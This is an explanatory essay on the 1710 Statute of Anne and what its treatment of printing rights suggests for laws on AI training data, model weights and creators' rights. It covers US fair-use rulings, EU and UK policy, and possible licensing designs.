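# The Statute of Anne as a model for control over AI training data and model weights

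## What the Statute of Anne replaced and what it enacted

The Statute of Anne, an act of the British Parliament that took effect on 10 April 1710, was the first copyright statute anywhere. It gave authors, and the people who bought manuscripts from them, a time-limited right to control the printing of books. Copyright today is a legal right to stop other people from copying a work. When the right ends, the work enters the public domain, which means anyone may copy it. England already had exclusive rights over books before 1710, but they belonged to members of a London guild, they had no end date, and writers could not hold them.

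Governments that write rules for artificial intelligence now have to decide who first holds a right, whether the holder can sell it, how long it lasts, and what the public gets in exchange. Parliament settled the same questions for print in the Statute of Anne, which makes the statute a tempting model. It is only partly true that the statute gave books to their authors, as people tend to remember.

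### The Stationers and their perpetual copies

The guild was the Stationers' Company. Its members got their name because they traded from fixed, or stationed, premises instead of travelling to sell their goods, according to Shakespeare Documented's *Worshipful Company Stationers and Newspaper Makers*. The association dated from 1403. In 1557 Queen Mary gave it a royal charter, under which only its members and people with a royal licence could print for sale in England.

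*Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* (Deazley 2008) describes how the company turned this collective monopoly into members' individual rights over particular books. A member who wanted to print a text obtained a licence from the company's wardens and entered the licence in the company's register, after which no other member could print the text. The company enforced the rule itself, and in December 1557 it fined Robert Caley four shillings for printing a book without the wardens' licence. Its Court of Assistants heard quarrels between members and seems to have arbitrated more often than it punished. Members had to take trade disputes there before going to any other court.

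The trade called the resulting right a "copy". L. Ray Patterson, an American legal historian whom Deazley quotes, described it as a private affair of the company in which the ordinary courts played no part. The right lasted for ever, and its owner could sell it or leave it in a will, within company rules. Authors did not belong to the company, so they could not own a copy, even of their own book. The register was also incomplete. By one estimate, publishers regularly entered 60 to 70 per cent of the books printed in London between 1576 and 1640.

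Alongside the register, the monarch could use letters patent to grant a printer the sole right to a book or class of books. Such grants covered Bibles and prayer books.

### The Licensing Act and its end

Deazley doubts many historians' reading of the charter of 1557 as a deal in which the Crown granted a monopoly in return for censorship. Of some 1,600 register entries between 1557 and 1571, only about fifty show official permission to print. By 1662, though, Parliament had joined censorship and ownership in one statute. Section 2 of the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* barred any private person from printing a book without an entry in the Stationers' register and a licence from an official. The Lord Chancellor or the senior judges licensed law books, a secretary of state licensed history and politics, and the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London licensed most of the rest. Section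 5 of the Act attached the sole right of printing to the same register entry. Anyone who copied a registered book lost the copies and owed six shillings and eightpence for each, half to the king and half to the owner.

The act also imposed England's first library deposit duty, which required three copies of each book, one for the king's library and one each for Oxford and Cambridge. It was in force from 1662 to 1679 and again from 1685 to 1695 (Deazley 2008, *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*).

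The Licensing Act lapsed after the two Houses disagreed over renewing it. A Commons committee recommended renewal in January 1695, the full House refused in February, and the Lords put the act back into the bill. On 17 April the Commons agreed on eighteen reasons for rejecting the Lords' amendment, hardly any of which concern freedom of speech. In the third, the Commons complained that the Stationers' Company could block "innocent and useful Books" and that its members could register other people's work as belonging "to themselves, and their Friends". In the eighth, they objected that scholars had to buy the classical authors from the Stationers at an "extravagant Price" in faulty editions and could not import better ones. In another, they pointed out that a bookbinder could not know whether the sheets he was binding came from the rightful owner. The Lords gave way the next day, and the act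 expired in May.

Edward Clarke, the member who reported those reasons, was a close friend of the philosopher John Locke, and the reasons plainly parallel a commentary Locke had written in 1694. Locke thought it "very unreasonable and injurious to learning" that anyone should own the right to print a book forever. For people who bought printing rights from living authors, he suggested a limit of 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the first printing, far longer than the term Parliament later chose.

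With the act gone, the register no longer bound outsiders. The Stationers could still keep order among themselves, but as Zimmerman notes in *The Statute of Anne and Its Progeny*, they could no longer stop other printers from publishing rival editions.

### From "securing" to "vesting"

The booksellers spent more than a decade lobbying for a new law. On 12 December 1709 a group of influential Stationers petitioned the Commons, complaining that others were reprinting books without the proprietors' consent, "even to their utter Ruin". They got leave to bring in a bill, and the House gave it a first reading on 11 January 1710.

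*Commentary on the Statute of Anne 1710* (Deazley, 2008) reconstructs that first draft as having six clauses. The draft banned unauthorised printing and importing, required registration with the Stationers, and kept the three deposit copies. It also created a check on excessive prices, let defendants plead a general denial, and allowed free import of classical works and other books first printed abroad. It set no time limits. Its preamble declared that authors had the "undoubted Property" in their writings as the product of their "Learning and Labour", and that people who bought from authors acquired the same property.

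The Commons rewrote the most important part of the draft. They changed its title from "Securing the Property of Copies of Books to the Rightful Owners thereof" to "Vesting" the copies in authors or purchasers "during the Times therein mentioned". Securing a property protects something that already exists and might well outlast the statute, whereas vesting gives someone a right, and a right that begins with a statute extends only as far as the statute provides. The Commons also removed the "undoubted Property" from the preamble and replaced it with a purpose, the "Encouragement of Learned Men to Compose and Write useful Books". The right became a sole liberty of printing for a fixed number of years "and no longer".

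Parliament could have chosen different copyright terms. A pamphleteer had proposed ten years, and Locke's proposed figures were circulating among his friends. The literary historian Mark Rose argues that the Commons took the terms of fourteen and twenty-one years from the Statute of Monopolies of 1624, which limited royal monopolies, and Deazley finds his argument convincing.

The bill reached the House of Lords on 16 March, already under its new title. On 3 April the House of Lords referred it to a committee, which could hear anyone it thought fit and was to meet at nine the next morning. The committee reported amendments that same day; the House of Lords agreed to them, passed the bill and sent it back to the Commons. Deazley dates the final passage to 5 April 1710. (Several monographs give the year as 1709, an error that Tallmo, in *The Statute of Anne, 1710*, corrects.)

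The Lords added four Scottish university libraries to the deposit list and wrote the act's last clause, which returned the right to the author for another fourteen years if the author was still alive when the first fourteen ended. This return of a sold right to its author is called reversion, and it differs from expiry, when the right ends for everybody. Rose supposes that the Lords thought fourteen years was too short but did not want to exceed the 1624 limit openly. Deazley's explanation is better. A single term of twenty-eight years would have stayed with whoever owned the copy, usually a bookseller, so splitting the term returned control to the writer. The clause is also the only one in the act that mentions authors without also mentioning proprietors or purchasers.

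### The provisions

The table follows the text that Parliament's *An Act for the Encouragement of Learning* gives.

| Subject | Rule from 1710 |
|---|---|
| Books already in print | 21 years from 10 April 1710, for the author if the author had not sold the copy, otherwise for the bookseller, printer or other buyer |
| New books, and manuscripts not yet published | 14 years from first publication, for the author and anyone to whom the author transferred the right |
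| Second term | 14 more years, returning to the author if still living |
| Acts needing consent | Printing, reprinting and importing; also selling copies known to be unauthorised. Consent had to be in writing, before two witnesses |
| Registration | Entry of the title in the Stationers' register before publication, for sixpence. No entry, no penalties against copiers. Free inspection for everyone |
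| Deposit | Nine copies on the best paper, before publication, for nine libraries in England and Scotland. £5 for each missing copy, plus its value |
| Price complaints | Anyone could complain of a high price to any of a list of bishops, judges and university heads, who could set a lower one. £5 for each book sold above it |
| Foreign-language books | Free import and sale of books in Greek, Latin or any other foreign language printed abroad |
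| Penalties for copying | Loss of the copies, which the owner had to turn into waste paper, and one penny for every sheet, half to the Crown and half to whoever sued |
| Lawsuits | Three months to begin an action; full costs to the defendant if the action failed |
| Older claims | No effect either way on printing rights that universities or others had, or claimed to have |

The word "copyright" does not appear in the act. According to Primary Sources on Copyright, an online archive, a bill of 1735 was the first to refer to the "Copy-Right" in a book. Booksellers wanted that bill because they found the three-month limit too short and the penalties too small.

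Seville, in *The Statute of Anne*, calls the machinery for controlling prices cumbersome and thinks the deposit of nine copies proved much more significant, though publishers found ways round it. Registration mattered because the penalties depended on it, and the Commons foresaw that the Stationers might refuse to enter an outsider's book. They therefore let a notice in the official *Gazette* count as registration and made a clerk who refused forfeit £20. But they worded the clause badly. Read literally, it gives the benefit of the notice to the person "so refusing", who is the clerk. The Commons had debated that word and changed it from "refused" at the third reading. The mistake remained until Parliament replaced the act in 1842.

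The Statute of Anne gave rights to booksellers as well as authors, contrary to the popular story that it took books away from publishers and gave them to writers. Its title refers to "Authors or Purchasers". For books already in print, a bookseller who had bought the copy received the twenty-one-year term directly. For new books, the author held the right first but could assign it by contract, and the buyer then held it for the rest of the term. Zimmerman regards the mention of authors as a "pure rhetorical flourish", because the right covered only published works and no publisher of the period would print a book and leave the copyright with its writer.

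That goes a little too far, because the act changed who could own a copy. For the first time since 1557, a person outside the Stationers' Company could own one and enforce it, whether that person was a provincial printer, a Scottish bookseller or the author. The evidence does support Zimmerman's point about who ended up with the right in an ordinary sale. Whether the author's new position or the reversion clause helped in negotiations is a separate question.

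The Stamp Act of 1711 hints at how Parliament understood the new right. It taxed pamphlets and provided that if nobody paid the duty on a pamphlet of more than one sheet, the author and publisher would "lose all Property therein", even with a valid entry in the register. Anyone could then reprint it. Deazley takes this as a sign that members thought they could withdraw what they had granted. The inference is not conclusive, because a legislature can confiscate older forms of property too, but the provision fits "vesting" better than "securing".

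### What historians think it was for

The legislators never defined "copy", "property" or "right". They also kept language from the discarded draft in the preamble to the registration clause, which still refers to property "secured" to its proprietor. The saving clause for older claims allowed the booksellers to argue, in decades of litigation, that a perpetual right had survived alongside the statutory one. These ambiguities have allowed historians to give quite different accounts of the statute's purpose.

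Patterson called the Statute of Anne "a trade-regulation statute directed to the problem of monopoly in various forms". In his view, it belongs to a line of press and trade regulation going back to a Star Chamber decree of 1586, and authors are incidental to it. The statute's price controls, fixed terms and opening of ownership to outsiders fit this view well.

John Feather, a historian of publishing, argues that the leading booksellers got what they wanted from the statute, which was legal recognition of their copies and a remedy against pirates. He describes the result as "the continued dominance of English publishing by a few London firms". In his view the missing definitions also suited the trade, whose leading members had no interest in precise terms because they knew exactly which customary practices the law was protecting.

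Deazley objects that Feather passes over what the booksellers lost. The Act let anyone import competing editions of foreign-language works, which made up about a tenth of London's output in 1709 (77 of the 782 publications that can be traced to a particular printer or publisher). It also tripled the number of deposit copies. Booksellers had only three months to sue and risked paying the other side's full costs. Deazley also disagrees with Patterson, arguing that curbing monopoly was a side effect of the Act. He sees its core as a "cultural quid pro quo" in which Parliament offered a finite right so that learned people would keep producing useful books, with the reading public as a party to the bargain.

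The phrase "encouragement of learning" may, however, be weak evidence of the statute's purpose. It appeared in the title of the booksellers' draft, and Zimmerman shows that the Stationers had used similar language about themselves for years. She adds that few people in Britain could read, so the phrase probably referred to learning among a small educated circle. She guesses that the statute was a compromise between a persistent lobby and a Parliament that disliked monopolies, and she thinks the record is too thin to establish more.

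The amendments are better evidence than the slogans because they show what members changed in the trade's draft. Members removed the claim to a pre-existing property, put an end date on the right, let people outside the trade own it and, in the Lords, returned it to living authors. These changes count against the idea that Parliament merely codified Stationers' custom. They do not decide between Patterson and Deazley, since a legislature hostile to monopoly would have made most of the same changes as one keen on useful books, and only the reversion clause clearly favours Deazley.

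Feather's claim still holds in a narrower form. It is mainly about who controlled publishing after 1710, so evidence of Parliament's good intentions cannot refute it. Anyone who cites the statute today as a precedent for creators' rights is relying on something like Deazley's account of its aims, and needs to address Feather's account of its results.

### Training data, weights and outputs

Applying the comparison to AI requires a rough idea of how a model is made. A developer, the organisation that trains the model, begins by collecting training data. For a chatbot, this is mostly text, including books, news articles, forum posts and computer code, along with material such as people's ratings of earlier answers. The model starts as a very large set of numbers with arbitrary values. In the main stage of training, software has the model predict the next word or word fragment in a passage,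 compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

Weights are the numbers that training produces. Together they determine how the model behaves, and someone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model without the training data. Some developers publish the file, and their models are called open-weight models. Others keep it secret. Outputs are the text, images, code and other material that the trained model produces when people use it. Models can sometimes reproduce passages from the training data nearly word for word, although weights do not store that data the way a library stores books.

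Modern copyright law protects expression, the particular form a person gives to a work, such as the wording of a novel, the composition of a photograph, or the code of a program. It does not protect facts or ideas. A historian who discovers when the Stationers registered a play can stop others from reprinting the chapter about it, but cannot stop them from repeating the date or adopting the chapter's theory. Seville notes that people did not yet widely discuss this distinction in the eighteenth-century debates. The statute of 1710 covered the printing of books, and a reader was free to learn whatever a book contained.

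Copyright leaves much of what goes into an AI system unprotected. A short story in the training data is an expressive work, but a temperature reading, a record of which link a user clicked, or a rater's mark that one answer is better than another is not. Copyright does not protect such items individually, although it may cover a creative selection or arrangement of them. Weights also fit the old categories badly, since an automated process computes them and no person chooses each value.

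To train a model on a novel, a developer makes complete copies of the text, which is the kind of act copyright has always been concerned with. But the developer makes them to extract patterns of language and information, much of which copyright leaves free.

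## Deciding what right writers and artists should have over AI training

A right over AI training has to exist before a law can settle who holds it or how long it lasts. The Statute of Anne offers less guidance on whether to create such a right than its reputation suggests. It dealt with printed copies, so someone who copied out a whole book by hand to study it did not break the act. Modern copyright covers almost every kind of copying, including the copies a developer makes when assembling training data. Whether a developer needs permission therefore depends mostly on each country's exceptions, which are quite different in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

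### Fair use in the American courts

The American exception is fair use, which judges apply case by case, weighing four factors. The first is the purpose of the copying, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning the copy serves a different purpose from the original. The others are the nature of the work (a novel gets more protection than a factual summary), how much of it the defendant took, and how the copying affects the work's market. Congress gave no formula for combining them. Purpose and market effect usually matter most, and judges in the AI cases have disagreed about both.

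Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on the training of chatbots in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the developer of the Claude models, which had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites and had also bought and scanned printed ones. Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, calling it "transformative—spectacularly so". The US government has since repeated those words in another case (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*, 2026). Alsup treated building a permanent library of pirated copies as a separate use and held that it was not fair. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) calls this split somewhat nuanced. Anthropic later settled the part of the case about the pirated library. Alsup saw no harm in the competing books that a model might help to produce, and compared the authors' objection to a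 complaint about schools teaching children to write.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta over its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative, but he rejected the comparison between training a model and teaching schoolchildren to write, because a model can produce far more competing novels and biographies than a person can. He thought these works could shrink the market for the originals even if none of them copied anyone's wording. Lawyers now call this argument market dilution, and *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) traces it to this ruling. Meta still won because the plaintiffs presented hardly any evidence of dilution.

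EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that both decisions depend on the evidence in their own cases. A trial judge's ruling also does not bind other courts.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

An appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time on 29 September 2026, in a case about a much simpler system. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of American court judgments. Nobody owns the judgments, but Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of each point of law, and link them to the passages they summarise. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from about ten million judgments.

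Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) describes how the copying happened. Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos to train its engine to match questions with the passages that answer them. Each memo posed a legal question and offered four to six passages, which the drafters labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw's editors had linked to the headnote, so Ross benefited from the editors' matching as well as their wording. The trial judge compared the texts and found that the memos followed 2,243 headnotes so closely that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

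The Third Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair. Brinsa (2026) goes through the reasoning factor by factor in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. Ross argued that its users never saw a headnote, only public judgments. The court set aside this intermediate step and compared the purposes of the two products. Both helped researchers find relevant law, which made the use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross also cited cases in which programmers had lawfully copied software to make compatible products. That copying had been necessary, but Ross could have written its questions from ten million free judgments. It used the headnotes because they were quicker, which the court said did not justify copying.

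The second factor slightly favoured Ross because of the headnotes' factual character. Ross had taken less than 0.1 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but this did not help it because the court treated each headnote as a complete work. Ross itself supplied the evidence of market harm. It had run advertisements comparing its service with Westlaw, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

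The court said little about generative AI. Montgomery-Reeves observes that Ross's system "was not a generative AI", because it returned existing passages and created no new expression, and describes the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers still expect to test the reasoning in the chatbot cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026), writing for a rights holders' lobby, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling should worry companies defending generative AI cases. On the other side, Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got "merger" wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect a form of words when there are only a few ways to express the idea, which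 is a real concern with one-sentence statements of law.

Madigan's warning is right for some products but overstated for others. If purpose means the purpose of the finished product, a general chatbot has many. It does much the same job as a newspaper when it summarises the morning's events, but it doesn't compete with thrillers when it drafts a letter to a landlord, even if it learned English syntax partly from them. The court's point about necessity is harder for developers to answer, because they can train on public domain and licensed text and would have to show how much worse the resulting model would be.

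### The OpenAI cases and market dilution

The next big ruling should come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in September 2023, and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. A dozen similar cases ended up in Stein's court, and in September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Stein had not ruled by the start of December 2026. The Ross decision does not bind him, because New York is in a different appeals circuit.

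Outsiders filed 56 briefs. Kang counts 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and eight for neither. At least 44 discuss market dilution. Entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that genre fiction authors would worry more "about us substituting for them on Amazon" as the models improved. Authors Alliance, for which Kang writes, replied that this is "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave the example of readers who buy AI-assisted romances instead of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels. It argued that copyright gives Quinn no power to keep the new books off the market if they copy nothing of hers.

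The US government sided with OpenAI on 1 September and called dilution a "deeply flawed" theory. It argued that a court should judge outputs separately from training, and that a new work in the same genre does not cause the kind of harm that matters for fair use. Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the filing surprised key federal agencies, so it may not represent a settled view across the administration. The law professor Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that individual rights are a poor fit for a speculative collective harm, though he accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" might count in some circumstances.

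History supports the defendants. Under the act of 1710, a bookseller whose collection of sermons lost its readers to a better collection had no claim, and copyright has never protected anyone against new books as such. But the plaintiffs can appeal to the act's purpose. If copyright is meant to get people to write useful books, then copying that makes writing them unprofitable matters, however the rival books are worded. The Authors Alliance brief gives a reason not to put such a rule into fair use, warning that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". A judge who accepted dilution against OpenAI would have trouble explaining why it did not also apply to a prolific human imitator, while a legislature could confine the rule to training.

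The parties also disagree about lost licence fees. In its own brief, the Copyright Alliance cites deals such as OpenAI's with the Associated Press in 2023 and Amazon's with *The New York Times* in 2025 as evidence of a working market. Sag answers that owners cannot claim the market for a transformative use, and that a licence bought for access or to avoid a lawsuit does not prove a wider market. Developers pay partly because they might lose in court, so the argument is circular when publishers cite the payments as a reason the developers should lose. The deals do show that licensing large, organised collections is practical, but they are much weaker evidence that licensing would work for individuals, such as a photographer with a blog.

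Stein could also rule separately on different uses, as Alsup did. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told Stein that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

### The European opt-out and British indecision

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive, passed before chatbots became popular, contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The first lets research organisations, libraries and museums copy lawfully accessible works for scientific research, and rights holders cannot prevent it. The second lets everyone else, including commercial developers, copy lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder has expressly reserved them. For material on the open web, the reservation must be readable by software.

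The EU's AI Act of 2024 builds on this. Developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for finding and respecting reservations, and must publish a summary of what they trained on. Recital 106 of the act applies the copyright duty to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the training took place. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) says the recital directly conflicts with the American filing. The two do conflict, although a recital explains the aims of an EU law and does not by itself create an obligation.

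British law is stricter on paper. Since 2014 it has allowed computational analysis of works without a licence only for non-commercial research, so a company that copies protected works in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs permission. In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out system like the EU's. It received 11,520 responses, and most respondents rejected the idea. Creators called opting out impractical, while some people in the technology sector complained that Britain would still be stricter than its competitors. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, drops the proposal as the preferred option without naming a new one. Ministers will gather more evidence, avoid intervening in the licensing market for now and work on best practice for disclosing training data.

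The government opens that report with the Statute of Anne, which it says let authors license their work to publishers for payment, "enabling them to make a living". It omits that the right usually ended up with purchasers. The government also calls its evidence on copyright's effect on AI development "limited and uncertain", and notes that most training is likely to take place in the most permissive countries. A strict rule about copying in Britain may therefore bring British writers very little. Parliament faced a similar problem in 1710, when it had to ban unauthorised imports as well as unauthorised printing.

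### Four possible designs

A legislature that wanted to settle the matter could choose among roughly four rules.

| Design | Can the creator refuse? | Is there payment? | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | No | Only for access, or by agreement | The training part of *Bartz* |
| Opt-out | Yes, by reserving the work in time | By bargaining after a reservation | EU directive of 2019 |
| Exclusive training right | Yes, without doing anything | By bargaining | "Learnright" proposal |
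| Payment without a veto | No | Yes, at a rate that a public body or statute sets | US compulsory licence for recording songs |

Allowing free use for training costs the least to administer. It does not legalize piracy or copying in a model's outputs. Publishers can still charge for archives behind a paywall, but people whose work is already on the open web get nothing.

The value of an opt-out as a compromise depends on whether the refusal reaches the developer. Many websites use a file called robots.txt, which lists pages that automated crawlers should leave alone. In the OpenAI litigation, the publisher Ziff Davis argued that ignoring this file amounted to breaking a technical lock. Kang notes that the court dismissed the claim because the instructions are "merely requests". Whoever runs a site also controls its file, so a novelist can reserve the text on her own website but not a copy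 that a reader posted elsewhere. She also cannot easily remove her book from a model that has already learned from it.

The act of 1710 put a similar burden on owners by requiring them to register their books. But there was one register, open to everyone, and an entry covered every copy of the book, wherever it was. A modern opt-out would be much fairer if it worked the same way, with a single public list of works instead of millions of separate files.

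Frank Pasquale, Thomas Malone and Andrew Ting propose the third design in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (2025). Their "learnright" would add to copyright holders' existing rights an exclusive right to license works for AI training. Judges would not have to decide whether training resembles reading or reprinting, because the statute would name training itself. Developers would need a license even if the copyright holder had never objected. Of the four designs, this is the closest to what Parliament did in 1710, when it named a specific act, printing, and granted control over it.

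Licensing is difficult because there are so many owners. The British government puts the inputs of a leading model in the billions, and Sag says that licensing content at internet scale is impossible. If finding and contracting with an owner cost only ten dollars per work, a billion works would cost ten billion dollars before any creator was paid. Collective licensing, in which one body grants permission on behalf of many owners, would reduce that cost, but it covers only owners who have joined.

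### Payment without a veto, and the bishops who could cut prices

Under the fourth design, developers may train on any work they have lawfully obtained and must pay for it. A committee of India's commerce ministry proposed such a scheme in December 2025. Creators could not opt out, and developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body that would distribute it.

Such a scheme needs somebody to set a price. The price-complaint clause of 1710 gave that power to officials such as bishops, judges and university heads. An official who received a complaint could summon the bookseller and examine the reasons for the price. If the official lowered it, the bookseller had to pay the complainant's costs, and a notice in the *Gazette* announced the new price. Historians know of no complaints made under the clause. Parliament repealed it in 1739, in the same act that banned the import of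 English books reprinted abroad.

Readers had understandable reasons not to use the price clause. A complainant would do all the work to save a few shillings, and every other buyer would get the lower price too. The officials had other duties, and the clause gave them no standard for a reasonable price. It also could not force a bookseller to print anything, so an owner who disliked the new price could let the book go out of print, and nobody else could lawfully supply it for the rest of the term.

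This carries over to training only partly. A large developer with a licensing bill of hundreds of millions of dollars would certainly complain, but the individual creator, whose share might be a few dollars, now has too little at stake to act. A public body would therefore have to set the rate without waiting for a complaint, and someone would have to argue for creators collectively when it did. The developer would also need a right to use the work at that rate, which readers in 1710 lacked.

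Fixed rates have also failed. In 1909 the US Congress let anyone record a song that had already been recorded with permission, for two cents a copy. The rate stayed at two cents until 1978, by which time consumer prices had risen roughly sevenfold. Musicians used the licence all the time, which was not true of the price-complaint clause, but inflation eroded songwriters' payments for decades because Congress left the rate unchanged. A panel of judges now revises it at regular intervals.

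### Would a training right encourage new works?

The purpose stated in the act's preamble, getting people to write useful books, is a test for all four designs. A training right passes if it leads to more or better new works than there would be without it. Fairness to people whose work developers have already used is a separate argument.

A 2025 European Parliament study of the economics of copyright and AI, written by the economist Christian Peukert, looks at how creators respond to AI. Some of the most direct evidence comes from research by Peukert and colleagues on Unsplash, a website where photographers offer pictures for free use. In 2020 Unsplash released a set of 25,000 photographs for AI research, including commercial research. The researchers compared contributors who had pictures in the set with those who did not, before and after the release. Photographers with pictures in the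 set left the site at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed uploaded new work substantially more slowly. Professionals and the more successful photographers reacted most strongly.

This is good evidence that creators notice training and dislike it, but weaker evidence that they create less. A photographer who stops uploading to Unsplash may be taking as many pictures as before and posting them elsewhere or keeping them offline. The contributors were already giving their work away, so they cannot have been reacting to a lost fee on the site. They seem to have objected to the use itself, or to the prospect of competing with its results. If so, a veto would help them more than a small payment would.

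Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in a 2024 study that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release. The fall was relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where it was less useful at the time. People had stopped asking questions because the chatbot answered them, not in protest. A training right over old posts would not have brought the questions back, though payments might have kept such a site running. The finding also provides, for one kind of writing, some of the evidence for the dilution argument that was missing in *Kadrey*. The same may not be true of novels, since people read novelists partly for who they are.

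The money may be spread too thinly to encourage new work. A levy of 2 per cent on 50 billion dollars of developers' revenue would raise a billion dollars, or one dollar per work if shared equally among a billion works. Most of it would also go to existing works, which were made without it. A scheme that followed the preamble's aim of encouraging people to write would favour new work and pay according to how much each work contributed to the model, if anyone could measure that reliably.

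There is also a case for free use under the same test, because works that people write and compose with AI's help count too. The US government argues that a mistaken fair use ruling would hold back creative and scientific progress. Present evidence doesn't show whether the gain from free use outweighs the loss from creators who withdraw. It does suggest that the loss is uneven, and greatest where a model serves the same purpose as the work it was trained on.

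### Licensing costs and the largest developers

The main competition argument against any training right is that small developers could not afford the licence fees. The US government told Stein that "only the largest technology companies might have the capital" to pay them, and that this would create an oligopoly which subsidised old media companies. It also argued that paid licensing would put American developers at a disadvantage against foreign competitors (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*).

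Ross Intelligence is a better example for this argument than any chatbot company. It was a start-up with a new kind of search engine, and it shut down in 2021, citing the cost of its lawsuit with Thomson Reuters, the dominant firm in the field. Thomson Reuters used the same headnotes to train an AI search function of its own. A company that also builds AI can use an exclusive right to refuse a rival a licence at any price. The court said Ross could have written its questions from the free judgments, which is fair enough in that case but will not help a start-up whose rival owns something with no free substitute.

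The objection has decent replies. The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, told Stein that OpenAI's unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem. Even if developers can use works for free, the computing power for a leading model costs more than most companies can raise. The objection is strongest against lump-sum deals, where a small developer and a giant face the same bill. If the fee is a percentage of revenue, a developer with no revenue owes nothing, and one with revenue of $1 million a year would owe $20,000 at the 2 per cent rate above.

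That reply is available only under the fourth design, because an owner with a veto can insist on a lump sum or refuse any deal. So the case for a payment right is strongest for the many scattered works on the open web, where arranging permission costs more than the permission is worth. A veto makes more sense for news archives and professional databases, because their owners are few and easy to find, and a model can replace the product it was trained on. Even there, the drafters of 1710 would probably have wanted someone to have the power to review the price.

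## Choosing between creators, publishers and platforms as first holder

Lawmakers who create a right to refuse AI training or charge for it must decide who holds that right first. In 1710 Parliament gave the rights in new books to their authors, but left the rights in books already in print with whoever owned them, usually a bookseller. People who cite the statute in support of creators have its rule for new books in mind. Developers, however, have trained mostly on work that came out before anyone thought of a training right, so the rule for existing books is the closer parallel.

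### Who the Stationers would be today

The Stationers had powers that different companies hold today. They owned the rights in books that other people had written, they kept the register, and until 1695 they did nearly all the lawful printing in England. Publishers, online platforms and AI developers can each look like their successors, and each comparison leads to a different rule about who should be the first holder.

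Publishers with large catalogues are the obvious candidates for a modern counterpart to the Stationers, since they accumulate rights by buying them from authors. They are much weaker than the Stationers were, because their rights expire and an author can now publish without them and keep the copyright. If publishers are the problem, a legislature can give the training right to the author and declare that older publishing contracts did not transfer it.

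Reddit, a discussion platform, reported in the prospectus for its 2024 stock market listing that it had signed data licensing contracts worth $203 million in total. Under its user agreement, users keep the copyright in their posts and give the company a non-exclusive licence, so they could license the same words to someone else. Reddit's power comes from having the whole collection on its servers and deciding who may copy it in bulk. Making users the first holders would change little, because they already hold the copyright. A rule for platforms has to cover the terms of use and access to the collection.

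AI developers resemble the Stationers in that few others can afford the machinery. But the Stationers wanted to exclude competitors, while developers want freedom to copy, much like the rival printers the Stationers complained about in 1709. Developers start to resemble the Stationers more closely when they buy exclusive access to an archive or keep a model's weights secret indefinitely. A legislature worried about that would ban exclusive data licences and limit how long developers can control a model. Giving authors another right to sell would not help much, since the richest developers could buy it.

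Publishers are the closest match for books, and platforms are the closest for everyday writing online. The comparison with developers is more useful for model weights than for training data.

### How the *Bartz* settlement divided $1.5 billion

*Bartz v. Anthropic* produced the largest sum yet divided between writers and publishers over AI. The parties settled the claim about Anthropic's pirated library, which Judge Alsup had held was not fair use, for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the settlement covers 482,460 listed books and pays about $3,100 for each before fees and costs. Owners had claimed 440,490 of the books, or 91.3 per cent.

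The judge cut the lawyers' fees to $101.6 million, and the money is divided only among claimed books. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*, a post on a blog that warns authors about bad deals, therefore puts the payment at about $3,127 per claimed book after costs. *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide from the Authors Guild, the American writers' organisation, says that a first instalment of $2,203.56 per undisputed book was due in the week of 23 November 2026.

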